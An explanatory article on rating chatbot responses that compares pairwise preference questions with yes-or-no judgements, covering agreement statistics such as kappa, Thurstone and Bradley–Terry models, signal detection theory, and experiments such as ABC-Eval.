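# Pairwise preference questions and yes-or-no judgements in rating chatbot responses

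## What raters are asked and how their answers are scored

Developers and researchers often evaluate a chatbot by asking raters to judge its responses. A rater may be a paid crowdworker, a student, the person who had the conversation, or another language model (an "LLM judge"). The judgements are used to rank chatbots and to train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a "reward model" to predict raters' judgements, then adjust the chatbot until its responses score well on that model.

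In a pairwise preference question, a rater compares two responses to the same message and says which is better, overall or in some named respect. A binary judgement is a yes-or-no answer about a single response. Binary judgements and grades on a scale, say from 1 to 5, are both forms of pointwise rating, since the rater judges each response on its own.

Most reward models learn from comparisons, on the assumption that people compare responses more reliably than they grade them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested that assumption and found no support for it. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, found that raters agreed more on most of the yes-or-no questions than on most of the comparisons. How strongly such results count against comparisons depends on what the raters saw, which answers they could give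 and which statistic the researchers computed.

### One message, two responses, four questions

Suppose a user writes: "My sister forgot my birthday again. I know it's silly, but it has bothered me all day." Response A reads: "That isn't silly. It hurts when someone close forgets you, and more so the second time. Has she been in touch today?" Response B reads: "Call her tonight and tell her calmly that it hurt. Then put both your birthdays in a shared calendar." The user then rates both responses by answering four questions, with wording based on items from *AttuneBench* (2026), by Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, in which people annotated their own emotional conversations with chatbots.

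| Type of question | Wording | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | Which response do you prefer? | A |
| Preference in a named respect | Which response gives more helpful direction? | B |
| Observed behaviour | Did the response ask a follow-up question? | A: yes. B: no |
| Preferred behaviour | Did you want the response to ask a follow-up question? | No |

The overall preference shows which response this user would rather have had, all things considered. It doesn't show why, by how much, or whether either response was good, since A might be the better of two poor responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev measured the margin by also asking raters whether the better response was a little better or much better. Asking which response is better in a particular respect narrows down the reason, but the answer is still relative, so B can win on direction even if its advice is bad.

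Answering the observed-behaviour question requires no opinion. Someone who loves follow-up questions and someone who hates them should both answer yes for A, which is one reason to expect high agreement on questions of this type. The answer doesn't show whether the user wanted the behaviour. The preferred-behaviour question covers that, and a single answer applies to both responses because it concerns the user's wish. Two raters can differ on it without either being wrong. The overall preference gives no sign that A, the response this user preferred, did something the user did not want. Seeing that requires both yes-or-no answers.

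### From answers to scores

Comparisons are scored by win rate. If raters choose system X's response x times and system Y's response y times, X's win rate is x/(x + y). In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a bot and choose between two candidate responses at every turn. When asked which response they would prefer in a long conversation, workers chose the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot's in 63% of turns against a copy of itself with no minimum response length, 48% against a much smaller BlenderBot, and 80% against a model not trained on dialogue data. A system's win rate therefore depends on its opponent. Placing many systems on one scale requires a statistical model, such as Thurstone's or the Bradley–Terry model, and if raters may answer "tie", researchers must decide how to count ties.

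Researchers score yes-or-no judgements as the percentage of yes answers. Finch and colleagues computed the share of a bot's turns that showed a given behaviour. About 10% of turns across their four chatbots ignored what the user had just said, a figure that can be interpreted without comparing it to another system's. But the figure depends on where raters set the threshold between no and yes. Smith and colleagues found that their single-response scores depended heavily on the day of collection, perhaps because different workers were online, so they eventually had all four of their models rated at the same time to cancel this out.

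In both formats, researchers can score the same answers in different ways. Smith and colleagues compared BlenderBot with a copy that had no minimum length. BlenderBot's win rate was 67% when they counted turns, and 74% when they counted each conversation as one win for whichever model took more of its turns. Both figures come from the same answers and exclude the opening turn. To compare yes rates with win rates, the researchers repeatedly drew samples of ratings for two models and counted how often one model's score was higher.

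### Agreement and the part luck plays in it

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Some of those matches come from luck, and how many depends on how the raters spread their answers. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if each rater answered at random but kept their own frequencies of yes and no. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

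If two raters judge the same 100 responses and each says yes to 90, we would expect them by chance to both say yes on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both say no on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so Pe is 82%. If they actually agree on 84, then κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. Kappa is low because each rater said no to ten responses, but only two of those were the same. Had each rater said yes to half the responses, Pe would be 50%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

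Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters, with missing answers, and with ordered scales, where a 1 against a 5 is a worse mismatch than a 4 against a 5. With two raters and yes-or-no answers, it is usually close to kappa (0.12 in the example above).

Kappa can be low even when the raters are good, if most items have the same true answer. Two raters who are each correct 95% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, agree on 90.5% of items regardless of how many true answers are yes. But their kappa is 0.81 if the true answer is yes for half the items, 0.45 if it is yes for 95%, and 0.14 if it is yes for 99%. *AdversaBench* (2026), in which LLM judges decide whether a response violated the behaviour expected of it, traces this "high-agreement, low-κ paradox" to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti.

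Researchers handle this problem differently. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside alpha and kappa, because in some safety tests nearly every answer is "no". *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) drops kappa for its deliberately lopsided validation sets and relies on raw agreement and two substitutes, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK is kappa with the luck term fixed at 50% for two answers, while AC1 has a luck term that shrinks as answers become more lopsided. On the 100 responses above, PABAK gives 0.68 and AC1 about 0.80, against kappa's 0.11. The substitutes are steadier, but PABAK for two answers is just raw agreement on a different scale (2 × Po − 1), so it cannot show whether raters find the same exceptions. When the exceptions matter most, as with rare harmful responses, the most useful figure is how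 many of them the raters share, which here is two out of ten.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether an assistant applies a remembered user preference only where the situation calls for it. Each item pairs a situation where the preference should guide the answer with one where it should not. Two annotators independently checked 200 such pairs.

| What the annotators judged | Judgements | Raw agreement | Kappa |
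|---|---|---|---|
| Does the preference apply in this situation? | 400 | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 400 | 100% | undefined |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 400 | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Do the two situations make a controlled pair? | 200 | 99.5% | 0.000 |
| Is this candidate reply acceptable? | 1,580 | 87.72% | 0.728 |

On validity, both annotators said yes 400 times. The agreement expected by chance is then 100%, and kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. On naturalness, one annotator rejected three requests and the other rejected six different ones. Their agreement was 97.75%, slightly below the 97.77% expected by chance, so kappa is slightly negative. The row for candidate replies has the lowest raw agreement but the second-highest kappa, because both answers were common there and the agreement expected by chance was only about 55%.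 Nearly all the requests may well have been natural, as the annotators judged, but their 97.75% agreement is not evidence that they could recognise an unnatural one.

Chance agreement affects the two formats differently. When researchers shuffle which response appears on the left and raters must choose one, raters pick each side about half the time, so they would agree by chance about 50% of the time. The share of "yes" answers to a yes-or-no question, its base rate, can be anything. For a question such as "Was the response insulting?", where the answer is nearly always no, raw agreement can make raters seem more reliable than they are, while kappa can make them seem very unreliable. Comparisons of agreement between the two formats should therefore include the base rates.

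Agreement figures are also hard to interpret without the exact rule for a match. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people rate responses separately and compare them directly, then derived a preference from each person's two separate ratings. When only identical preferences counted as a match, agreement was 54% for separate ratings and 59% for direct comparison. When "no preference" counted as a match with any answer, separate ratings had the higher agreement, at 86% against 81%. Kappa, weighted to treat A against B as a worse mismatch than A against no preference, was 0.38 for separate ratings and 0.40 for direct comparison. Ties also affect the results in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), by Norman, Rivera and Hughes, which compared 21 LLM judges with human preferences. The judge with the highest kappa on the MT-Bench comparisons matched the human choice 84.9% of the time but had a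 kappa of 0.511. With two equally common answers, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. Correcting for chance does not fully explain the gap between the two figures, because the 84.9% also excludes comparisons that the humans called a tie.

### Agreement, signal strength and validity

Raters can agree perfectly on a question that doesn't help compare chatbots. If asked whether each response contains at least one word, they will all give the same answer for every working chatbot. Such a question lacks signal strength, which is how reliably a given number of judgements tells two systems apart. Finch and colleagues measured signal strength by counting how many of the six possible pairings of their four chatbots each question could distinguish at the 5% significance level. With 32 conversations per bot, their label for invented or inaccurate facts distinguished all six pairs, while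 their label for insulting or hateful responses distinguished none because the bots almost never produced any.

Votes can also show clearly which system people prefer even when raters agree no more often than chance. Suppose 60% of people prefer system X's response to any given message and 40% prefer Y's, purely as a matter of taste. Two people drawn at random will make the same choice 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), which is the rate expected by chance, so kappa is zero. A thousand independent votes would still establish X's lead beyond reasonable doubt. A developer can use that result to choose between X and Y, but not to get a trustworthy label for each response.

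Consistent answers can still lack validity, meaning that they don't measure what the researcher set out to measure. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always picks the response in position A would agree with itself perfectly on every repeat, but its verdicts would be worthless. Other failures are harder to spot. Smith and colleagues compared BlenderBot with a copy that differed only in its minimum response length, and raters clearly and repeatedly favoured the version with longer responses. The win rate doesn't show whether that version was better to talk to or whether people who see two responses side by side simply lean towards the longer one. Smith and colleagues consider the second a likely part of the explanation.

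Validity is also the hardest of the three to test, because it requires an outside standard. Finch and colleagues checked how well outside raters' labels predicted the verdicts of the people who had held the conversations. Those verdicts are a reasonable standard for whether a conversation pleased its user, but a weak one for whether the chatbot's facts were right.

### Three choices that studies tend to change together

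The term "binary judgement" covers only a yes or no about one response, whereas a pairwise preference compares two responses. Switching from one to the other often also changes the number of possible answers (yes or no, five points on a scale, or A, B and neither) and how much the rater judges at once (a single turn or a whole conversation). The terms can be confusing because a forced choice between two responses also has exactly two answers, and Dsouza and Kovatchev, among others, speak of "binary" preference.

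| Experiment | One at a time | Comparison | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, by turn | Yes or no for each response | One of two responses | Little |
| Smith and colleagues, by conversation | 1 to 5, own conversation | One of two speakers, in conversations the rater took no part in | Number of answers; whether the rater took part |
| Finch and colleagues | Yes or no for each turn | One of two conversations, or neither | Number of answers; turn or conversation |
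| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 1 to 5 for each response | A, B or neither | Number of answers |

Finch and colleagues used a mixed design because a fair comparison of two turns needs identical conversations leading up to them, and real conversations with different bots diverge after the first exchange. As a result, their higher agreement on yes-or-no questions could come from judging one bot at a time, from having only two answers, or from reading one turn instead of thirty. Their questions also differed in content, since "contradicts something it said earlier" is a narrower idea than "consistency".

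The turn-by-turn experiment by Smith and colleagues comes closest to changing the format alone, but it also changed how the bot's replies were chosen. In the comparison condition, the response that the worker picked became the bot's actual reply, so each worker steered the conversation towards their own taste. Workers in the single-response condition had to continue with whatever the bot produced.

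## What models of human judgement predict about each format

Experiments rarely change the format alone, so theory helps predict what effect that change should have by itself. The relevant models come from psychology and statistics and long predate chatbots. They assume that a person who judges the same thing twice may get a different impression each time.

### From choices to a scale

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which covers comparisons of anything from handwriting to weights. Each item produces a reaction in the observer, which Thurstone called the "discriminal process". This reaction varies, so the same observer may choose A over B one time and B over A the next. How often the observer makes each choice indicates how far apart A and B are.

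Suppose response A has quality q_A, and a rater who reads it gets an impression equal to q_A plus random noise. The rater picks whichever response made the better impression. In the simplest version of the law, known as Case V, the noise is normally distributed, has the same standard deviation σ for every response, and is independent from one response to the next. Then:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((q_A − q_B) / (σ√2))

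Φ is the normal distribution function, so Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point z standard deviations above its mean. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. The √2 appears because a choice compares two noisy impressions, whose difference has standard deviation σ√2.

The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one, and measures quality in units that absorb the noise:

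P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B))

Zermelo described this model in 1928, and Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) recounts. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) lists aligning machine-learning systems with people's preferences as one of the model's applications. When developers use the Bradley–Terry model to train a reward model, the reward model's score for a response serves as q.

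Smith and colleagues reported that BlenderBot won 63% of turns against its copy with no minimum length and 80% against the model without dialogue training. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these win rates correspond to quality gaps of ln(0.63/0.37) = 0.532 and ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386. The copy should therefore lead the model without dialogue training by 0.854 and win 70% of turns against it. Thurstone's formula predicts 69%. The two formulas give similar predictions except when one side nearly always wins.

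### What comparisons leave out

Both formulas contain only the difference in quality. If A has quality 2 and B has quality 1, Bradley–Terry predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. If both qualities were 10 lower, the prediction would still be 73%, though the original pair might be excellent and the lower pair useless. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that adding a constant to every quality leaves the predictions of any model in this family unchanged, so they fix the average at zero by convention. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this ambiguity. To find out whether any response is acceptable, researchers need other information, such as a yes-or-no question or a reference response that they already know to be barely acceptable.

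The scale's unit is also relative, because the models measure gaps between systems in multiples of the noise in raters' judgements. If raters start to read carelessly, every win rate moves towards 50% and the systems seem closer together.

Placing many items on one scale also requires comparisons that link them all, directly or through other items. Shah and colleagues showed that the error depends on which pairs raters compare. When raters compare every pair equally often, or compare everything with one central item, the total squared error for m items and n comparisons grows in proportion to m²/n. If they compare each item only with its neighbours in a line, the error in the worst case grows at least as fast as m³/n.

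### A yes-or-no answer as an impression and a threshold

Yes-or-no judgements have their own theory. Engineers developed signal detection theory in the early 1950s, and typical early experiments asked listeners whether they could hear a faint tone in noise, as Düvel and Kopiez (2022) recount in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*. Applied to chatbots, the theory gives the rater the same noisy impression as before, but the rater now says yes if the impression exceeds a threshold c:

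P(yes) = Φ((q − c) / σ)

d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between a good and a bad response, in standard deviations of the noise. If d′ = 1, with the bad response at 0 and the good one at 1, an unbiased rater's threshold is halfway between them, at 0.5. The rater says yes to the good response with probability Φ(0.5), which is 69%, and no to the bad one equally often. In general, the accuracy of an unbiased yes-or-no judge is Φ(d′/2).

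If the same rater sees both responses and picks the better one, the difference between the two impressions has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2. The rater is right when that difference is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76%. The general formula is Φ(d′/√2). Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015) give the same 76% for an unbiased choice at d′ = 1 in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*. For a yes-or-no judge to be right 76% of the time, the good and bad responses would have to be 1.41 standard deviations apart.

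These accuracies also determine how often two independent raters agree, because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement is 0.69² + 0.31², or 57%, for yes-or-no answers and 0.76² + 0.24², or 64%, for comparisons. Theory therefore predicts more agreement for comparisons even when both raters have the ideal threshold.

Raters who set different thresholds agree less on yes-or-no judgements. Suppose a lenient rater's threshold is −0.5 and a strict rater's is 1.5. The lenient rater says yes to the good response 93% of the time and the strict rater only 31% of the time, so they agree on it 33% of the time. By symmetry, they agree on the bad response equally often. Their agreement on comparisons stays at 64%, because picking the better of two impressions requires no threshold. The table assumes equal numbers of good and bad responses and includes kappa, which corrects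 for agreement by chance.

| Question and thresholds | Average accuracy | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, both raters at 0.5 | 69% | 57% | 0.15 |
| Yes or no, one at 0 and one at 1 | 67% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Yes or no, one at −0.5 and one at 1.5 | 62% | 33% | 0.04 |
| Yes or no, both at −0.5 | 62% | 72% | 0.10 |
| Comparison, any thresholds | 76% | 64% | 0.27 |

In the fourth row, both raters are lenient, and each says yes to 81% of responses. They agree on 72% of responses, more than on comparisons, mostly because they both say yes so often. Each is still less accurate than a rater with the ideal threshold. Yes-or-no questions can therefore produce higher raw agreement than comparisons even when the raters don't perceive anything more clearly.

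Yes-or-no raters can also agree more often because their question is easier to answer correctly. The calculation uses the same d′ for both formats, but a specific behaviour may be much easier to see than overall quality. If d′ is 4 for whether a response asks a follow-up question, unbiased yes-or-no raters will be right 98% of the time and agree on 96% of responses. The theory predicts an advantage for comparison only when both formats ask about the same thing.

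Researchers can separate a rater's threshold from the rater's ability to tell good from bad if they include responses for which they know the correct judgement. The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z is the inverse of Φ, a hit is a correct yes, and a false alarm is a yes that should have been a no. The lenient rater's rates of 93% and 69% give 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The strict rater's rates of 31% and 7% give −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1. The two raters are equally good at telling good responses from bad ones, although they agree on only a third of responses.

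Comparisons avoid thresholds, but raters can favour one position over the other. Düvel and Kopiez contrast the "criterion bias" of judging one item at a time with this "position bias" of choosing between two. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* notes that when an experiment presents two stimuli in turn, the result is independent of the observer's criterion only if the observer favours neither interval, and that several studies have found biases. In the example above, a rater who gives the left-hand response a bonus of one standard deviation is right 92% of the time when the better response is on the left and 50% when it is on the right, or 71% overall. Two raters with opposite biases of that size would agree on half the pairs, the rate expected by chance.

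### What an answer costs and how much it tells

Suppose n raters each read one response from system X and one from system Y, and X's responses are better by a small d′. If the raters answer a yes-or-no question about each response, with thresholds midway between the systems, the yes rates differ by about 0.40d′, with a standard error of about 0.71/√n. If they compare the two responses instead, X's win rate exceeds 50% by about 0.28d′, with a standard error of 0.5/√n. Dividing each difference by its standard error gives about 0.56d′√n in both cases, so the formats separate the systems equally well for the same amount of reading. Each comparison is more likely to be right than each yes-or-no answer, but it requires reading two responses instead of one.

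According to Düvel and Kopiez, choosing between two items in a perception experiment gives only slightly more statistical power than classifying items one at a time, so a study that uses single items needs slightly more participants.

Two things can favour comparison over yes-or-no judgement. One is noise that affects both of a rater's impressions together, such as a good mood. Thurstone's general law represents this with a correlation r between the two impressions, which reduces the variance of their difference to 2σ²(1 − r). With r = 0.5 and d′ = 1, the chooser's accuracy rises from 76% to 84%, while the yes-or-no judge's stays at 69%. The other is a base rate far from 50%. If about 95% of the answers for both systems are yes, the signal-to-error ratio for yes-or-no judgements falls to 0.33d′√n, and researchers need nearly three times as many raters to compensate.

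Information theory describes the same weakness in bits. An answer that is yes with probability p carries at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At p = 50% that is 1 bit, and at 95% it is about 0.29. About three-quarters of the 0.29 comes from the rare no, which carries 4.3 bits, against 0.07 for a yes. A question like this may still be worth asking if the rare no marks a dangerous response, but it is a slow way to rank two systems that both usually pass.

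Raters' errors reduce these figures further. In the example with d′ = 1, an unbiased yes-or-no answer gives about 0.11 bits of information on whether the response is good, and a comparison gives about 0.21 bits on which response is better. Since a comparison requires reading two responses, the two formats give almost the same amount of information per response read.

In one branch of perception research, yes-or-no questions are the more efficient format. Lesmes and colleagues cite earlier findings that yes-or-no estimates of the faintest detectable signal have a standard deviation 25–50% as large as forced-choice estimates from the same number of trials. They add that most laboratories still use forced choice, because yes-or-no results depend on the observer's threshold for saying yes. The efficiency advantage may not carry over to chatbots. It arises mainly because an observer who detects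 nothing in a forced-choice trial still finds the target half the time by guessing, so useful scores range only from 50 to 100%, whereas a chatbot's win rate can range from 0 to 100%.

### When comparing beats scoring

Scores on a scale look more informative than comparisons, because a score from 0 to 100 can take many values while a forced choice carries at most one bit. Anyone can also turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher, so it seems that asking for scores can never be worse.

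*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), by Shah, Parekh and colleagues, argued that this reasoning fails for people because they don't compare two things by scoring each one first. The researchers ran seven experiments on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 100 workers randomly assigned to score items or compare them. They then turned the scores into comparisons and counted errors. The table uses the revised figures from their 2015 paper.

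| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
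| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster in all seven tasks and more accurate in all but one, which was rating taglines for originality, clarity and relevance. That task is the most similar to judging a chatbot's writing. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "error" for those two tasks means disagreement between workers. The evidence for comparison is therefore stronger for tasks about physical quantities than for matters of taste.

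Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem about the error that remains after combining many answers. Suppose workers give n answers about m items. Let σ_s be the standard deviation of the noise in a score and σ_c that of the noise in a comparison. For the best possible method in the worst case, the mean squared error per item is:

- for scores, mσ_s²/n
- for comparisons, between 0.0008k × mσ_c²/n and (5/k²) × mσ_c²/n

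The number k equals Φ(2B/σ_c) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_c)), where B is the maximum distance of any item's quality from the average. The theorem requires Thurstone's Case V to hold, the noise in scores to be normal, n to be large, σ_c and B to be known, and workers to cover all items or pairs equally.

Both errors depend on m and n in the same way, so which format is better depends only on the noise and the range of quality. If comparing is better for ten items, it is also better for a thousand. But the theorem identifies the better format only in extreme cases. Even when k is at its maximum of 1/4, the theorem guarantees that comparisons are better only if scores are about nine times (√80) as noisy as comparisons, and that scores are better only if their noise is below about 1.4% of the noise in comparisons. Shah and colleagues left the exact boundary to future work and advised trying both formats on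 a few items with known answers to measure the noise.

They also tested the combined estimates on three of the tasks, using five randomly chosen workers per format. Comparisons gave a lower squared error than scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and pitch (0.444 against 0.508). Scores gave a slightly lower error for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), where the two formats had been almost equally noisy. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

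Another common argument for comparison is that people use scales differently, so one reviewer's 7 may be another's 4. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves that scores can still contain useful information beyond their order, although many researchers have concluded that only the order is worth keeping. In the paper's simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Each reviewer has a private scale, and the analyst knows only that better items get higher scores on it. Since each reviewer scores only one item, an analyst who uses only each reviewer's ordering has to guess which item is better.

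Always choosing the item with the higher score is not guaranteed to beat guessing. If the second reviewer adds a full point to everything and true qualities lie between 0 and 1, the second reviewer's item always gets the higher score but is better only half the time. Wang and Shah proved that no fixed rule beats guessing for every possible pair of scales, but a randomised rule does. The rule is to choose the higher-scored item with probability (1 + w)/2, where w is any strictly increasing function of the gap g between the scores that stays between 0 and 1, such as g/(1 + g).

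Suppose the items have true qualities of 0.8 and 0.3. If the generous reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3, the gap is 0.5, and the rule picks the better item 33% of the time. If the generous reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, the gap is 1.5, and it picks the better item 80% of the time. The average is 57%. The rule works because the gap is always larger when the better item has the higher score.

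Wang and Shah extended the result to larger groups of reviewers, where the mean or median score is again not guaranteed to beat guessing. They also extended it to ranking many items when each reviewer scores a pair, provided that every true ranking is equally likely before any scores are seen. A drawback of the rule is that it sometimes rejects the higher-scored item even when the reviewers' scales match perfectly. The results also require each reviewer's scores to be consistent with that reviewer's own ranking. Wang and Shah had peer review and careful laboratory tests in mind, and they note that quick crowdsourced tasks may not meet this condition.

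The theorems also do not cover yes-or-no answers, because a rater can say yes to two responses of different quality. If one rater says yes to everything and another says no to everything, no rule can extract any information from their answers, but comparisons by the same two people could still be informative.

### When quality is more than one thing

The models so far assume that each response has a single quality, which all raters perceive with some noise. *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) describes Thurstone's law as a way of turning comparisons into one-dimensional quality scores. Thurstone's *The Measurement of Psychological Value* (1929) lists as a postulate that measurement "describes only one attribute of the object". But a chatbot's response has many attributes, and an overall preference question leaves each rater to decide how much each one counts.

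Suppose response A scores 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, while response B scores 5 and 7. Two raters perceive these scores perfectly, but Rater 1 weights accuracy at 0.7 and warmth at 0.3, and Rater 2 does the reverse.

| | Response A | Response B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate? (yes if 6 or more) | Both raters: yes | Both raters: no | |
| Is it warm? (yes if 6 or more) | Both raters: no | Both raters: yes | |
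| Rater 1's overall value | 7.5 | 5.6 | A |
| Rater 2's overall value | 5.5 | 6.4 | B |

The raters agree on all four yes-or-no answers and disagree on the preference. Their disagreement involves no noise, so training them or asking them to read more carefully would not help. Changing the format alone would not help either, because they would agree on the comparison "Which response is more accurate?" and could disagree on the yes-or-no question "Is this a good response?" If half of all raters are like Rater 1 and half like Rater 2, each response wins 50% of the time, and Thurstone's model assigns A and B equal quality, just as it would if nobody could tell them apart.

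With three attributes, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose each of three raters cares about only one attribute, and three responses score as follows.

| | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Response Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Response Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose three raters compare responses X, Y and Z, one judging by accuracy, one by warmth and one by brevity. X beats Y by two votes to one because it is more accurate and briefer. Y beats Z by two to one on accuracy and warmth, and Z beats X by two to one on warmth and brevity. Each rater ranks the responses consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle. A single quality score can't reproduce this cycle, because a score that puts X above Y and Y above Z must also put X above Z. Fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same quality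 and predicts 50% for every pair, although one response in each pair actually gets 67% of the votes. If the researchers collect votes only on X against Y and Y against Z, the model ranks X first and Z last and predicts that X would beat Z 80% of the time, when X would actually win only a third of the time.

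## Experiments that put human raters through both formats

Signal detection theory predicts that raters agree more on a comparison than on a yes-or-no question about the same quality. The most detailed experiments with human raters date from 2020 to 2023 and used chatbots far weaker than today's. In one, a user was likely to run into several problems, such as a contradiction or an ignored remark, in most 30-message conversations. Current chatbots make fewer obvious mistakes, so some of the results may not apply to them.

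### Labels for single turns, comparisons of whole conversations

Finch and colleagues designed a yes-or-no method called ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation) and tested it against three alternatives. 46 undergraduates held 400 conversations with four chatbots, 100 with each. Paid raters who had not taken part in them then judged the conversations by all four methods. The last column of the table shows signal strength, which is the average number of chatbot pairs, out of six, that a question separated at the 5% level.

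| Method | What raters answered | Median time | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Eval | Yes or no for each chatbot turn, on 16 behaviours | 25.6 min per conversation | 3.3 |
| Ratings by turn | 1 to 5 for each chatbot turn, on 8 qualities | 19.9 min per conversation | 3.3 |
| Ratings by conversation | 1 to 5 for the conversation, on 8 qualities | 2.8 min per conversation | 2.3 |
| Comparison | One of two conversations or neither, on 8 qualities | 4.4 min per pair | 0.8 |

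After seeing the results, the researchers kept a smaller set of behaviour labels, which took 15.2 minutes per conversation to apply. They also list comparison as taking 4.4 minutes per conversation, but their cost estimate is only consistent with 4.4 minutes per pair.

Second raters judged 100 of the conversations and 50 of the pairs. Raters generally agreed more on yes-or-no labels than on comparisons or 1–5 ratings. Agreement on comparisons and 1–5 ratings was about the same, except on overall quality, where raters agreed more when they compared two conversations than when they rated each one.

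The yes-or-no raters had more preparation. Before each task they labelled three practice conversations, saw their mistakes with explanations, and could continue only if they mislabelled no more than one or two turns in the last conversation. The instructions also gave them thresholds. A rater unsure whether a response was antisocial, for example, had to judge whether most people would find it shockingly inappropriate. Such guidance makes raters' thresholds more alike, which helps only the yes-or-no questions.

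Pilot tests suggest that splitting the labels into more, smaller tasks helped. Alpha among graduate students rose from 0.39 to 0.50 when the researchers made this change. In a later pilot with training, alpha was 0.43 for all four undergraduates and 0.45 for those who passed the screening, but the group was too small to show whether the screening mattered.

The 1–5 ratings, given both by turn and by conversation, help to separate the effect of the format from the effect of judging single turns. Rating each turn instead of each conversation raised the average number of separated pairs from 2.3 to 3.3, and switching from turn ratings to yes-or-no labels added almost nothing. For overall quality, ratings by turn separated four pairs, while ratings by conversation and comparisons separated one each. Most of ABC-Eval's advantage in signal strength therefore seems to come from judging single turns.

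Some of that advantage comes from sample size. The 32 conversations per chatbot in this test contain roughly 480 chatbot turns but yield only 32 comparisons for each pair of chatbots. With 32 votes and no ties, one chatbot has to win at least 23, or 72%, to reach the 5% significance level. If the significance tests counted every turn as independent evidence, they also overstated the strength of the turn-by-turn methods, because turns from one conversation tend to resemble each other. In the time raters needed for the final set of labels, they could have made about seven times as many comparisons, and with 224 votes a 57% win rate would have been enough to reach the same level.

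Judging a larger unit can also lower agreement. Lu and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 88% of individual replies but chose exactly the same set of acceptable replies in only 62% of situations. Each situation had about four replies, and if agreement on each reply were independent, the 88% rate alone would lead to identical sets about 60% of the time. A verdict on a whole conversation also combines many smaller judgements, though raters can reach the same verdict for different reasons.

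Finch and colleagues tested how well each question predicted the verdict of the student who had held the conversation. The yes-or-no labels generally did better than the matching ratings or comparisons. Comparisons did worst, even though the verdict used to test them was itself a choice between two conversations. The best predictors were questions about emotional understanding, relevance, consistency and common sense.

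Labels about factual knowledge predicted quality poorly, but one of them, the label for invented or inaccurate facts, was the only question that separated all six pairs of systems. A question can therefore be very good at telling systems apart by a trait that users barely notice, though that trait may still matter for other reasons. The researchers suggest that one rating per conversation may be the cheapest robust way to measure overall quality, and they recommend adding behaviour labels to find specific strengths and weaknesses.

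### The same conversations with other raters

Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, reused the 400 conversations to see whether the results depended on who did the rating. They covered comparisons and ratings of whole conversations, but not the yes-or-no labels. The table gives alpha within each group, averaged over the eight qualities. The numbers in brackets are the number of items that two people judged.

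| Group | People | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 32 | 0.28 (108 conversations) | 0.30 (54 pairs) |
| Students who only read the conversations | 8 | 0.26 (37 conversations) | 0.16 (19 pairs) |
| Chatbot developers | 3 | 0.50 (25 conversations) | 0.75 (11 pairs) |

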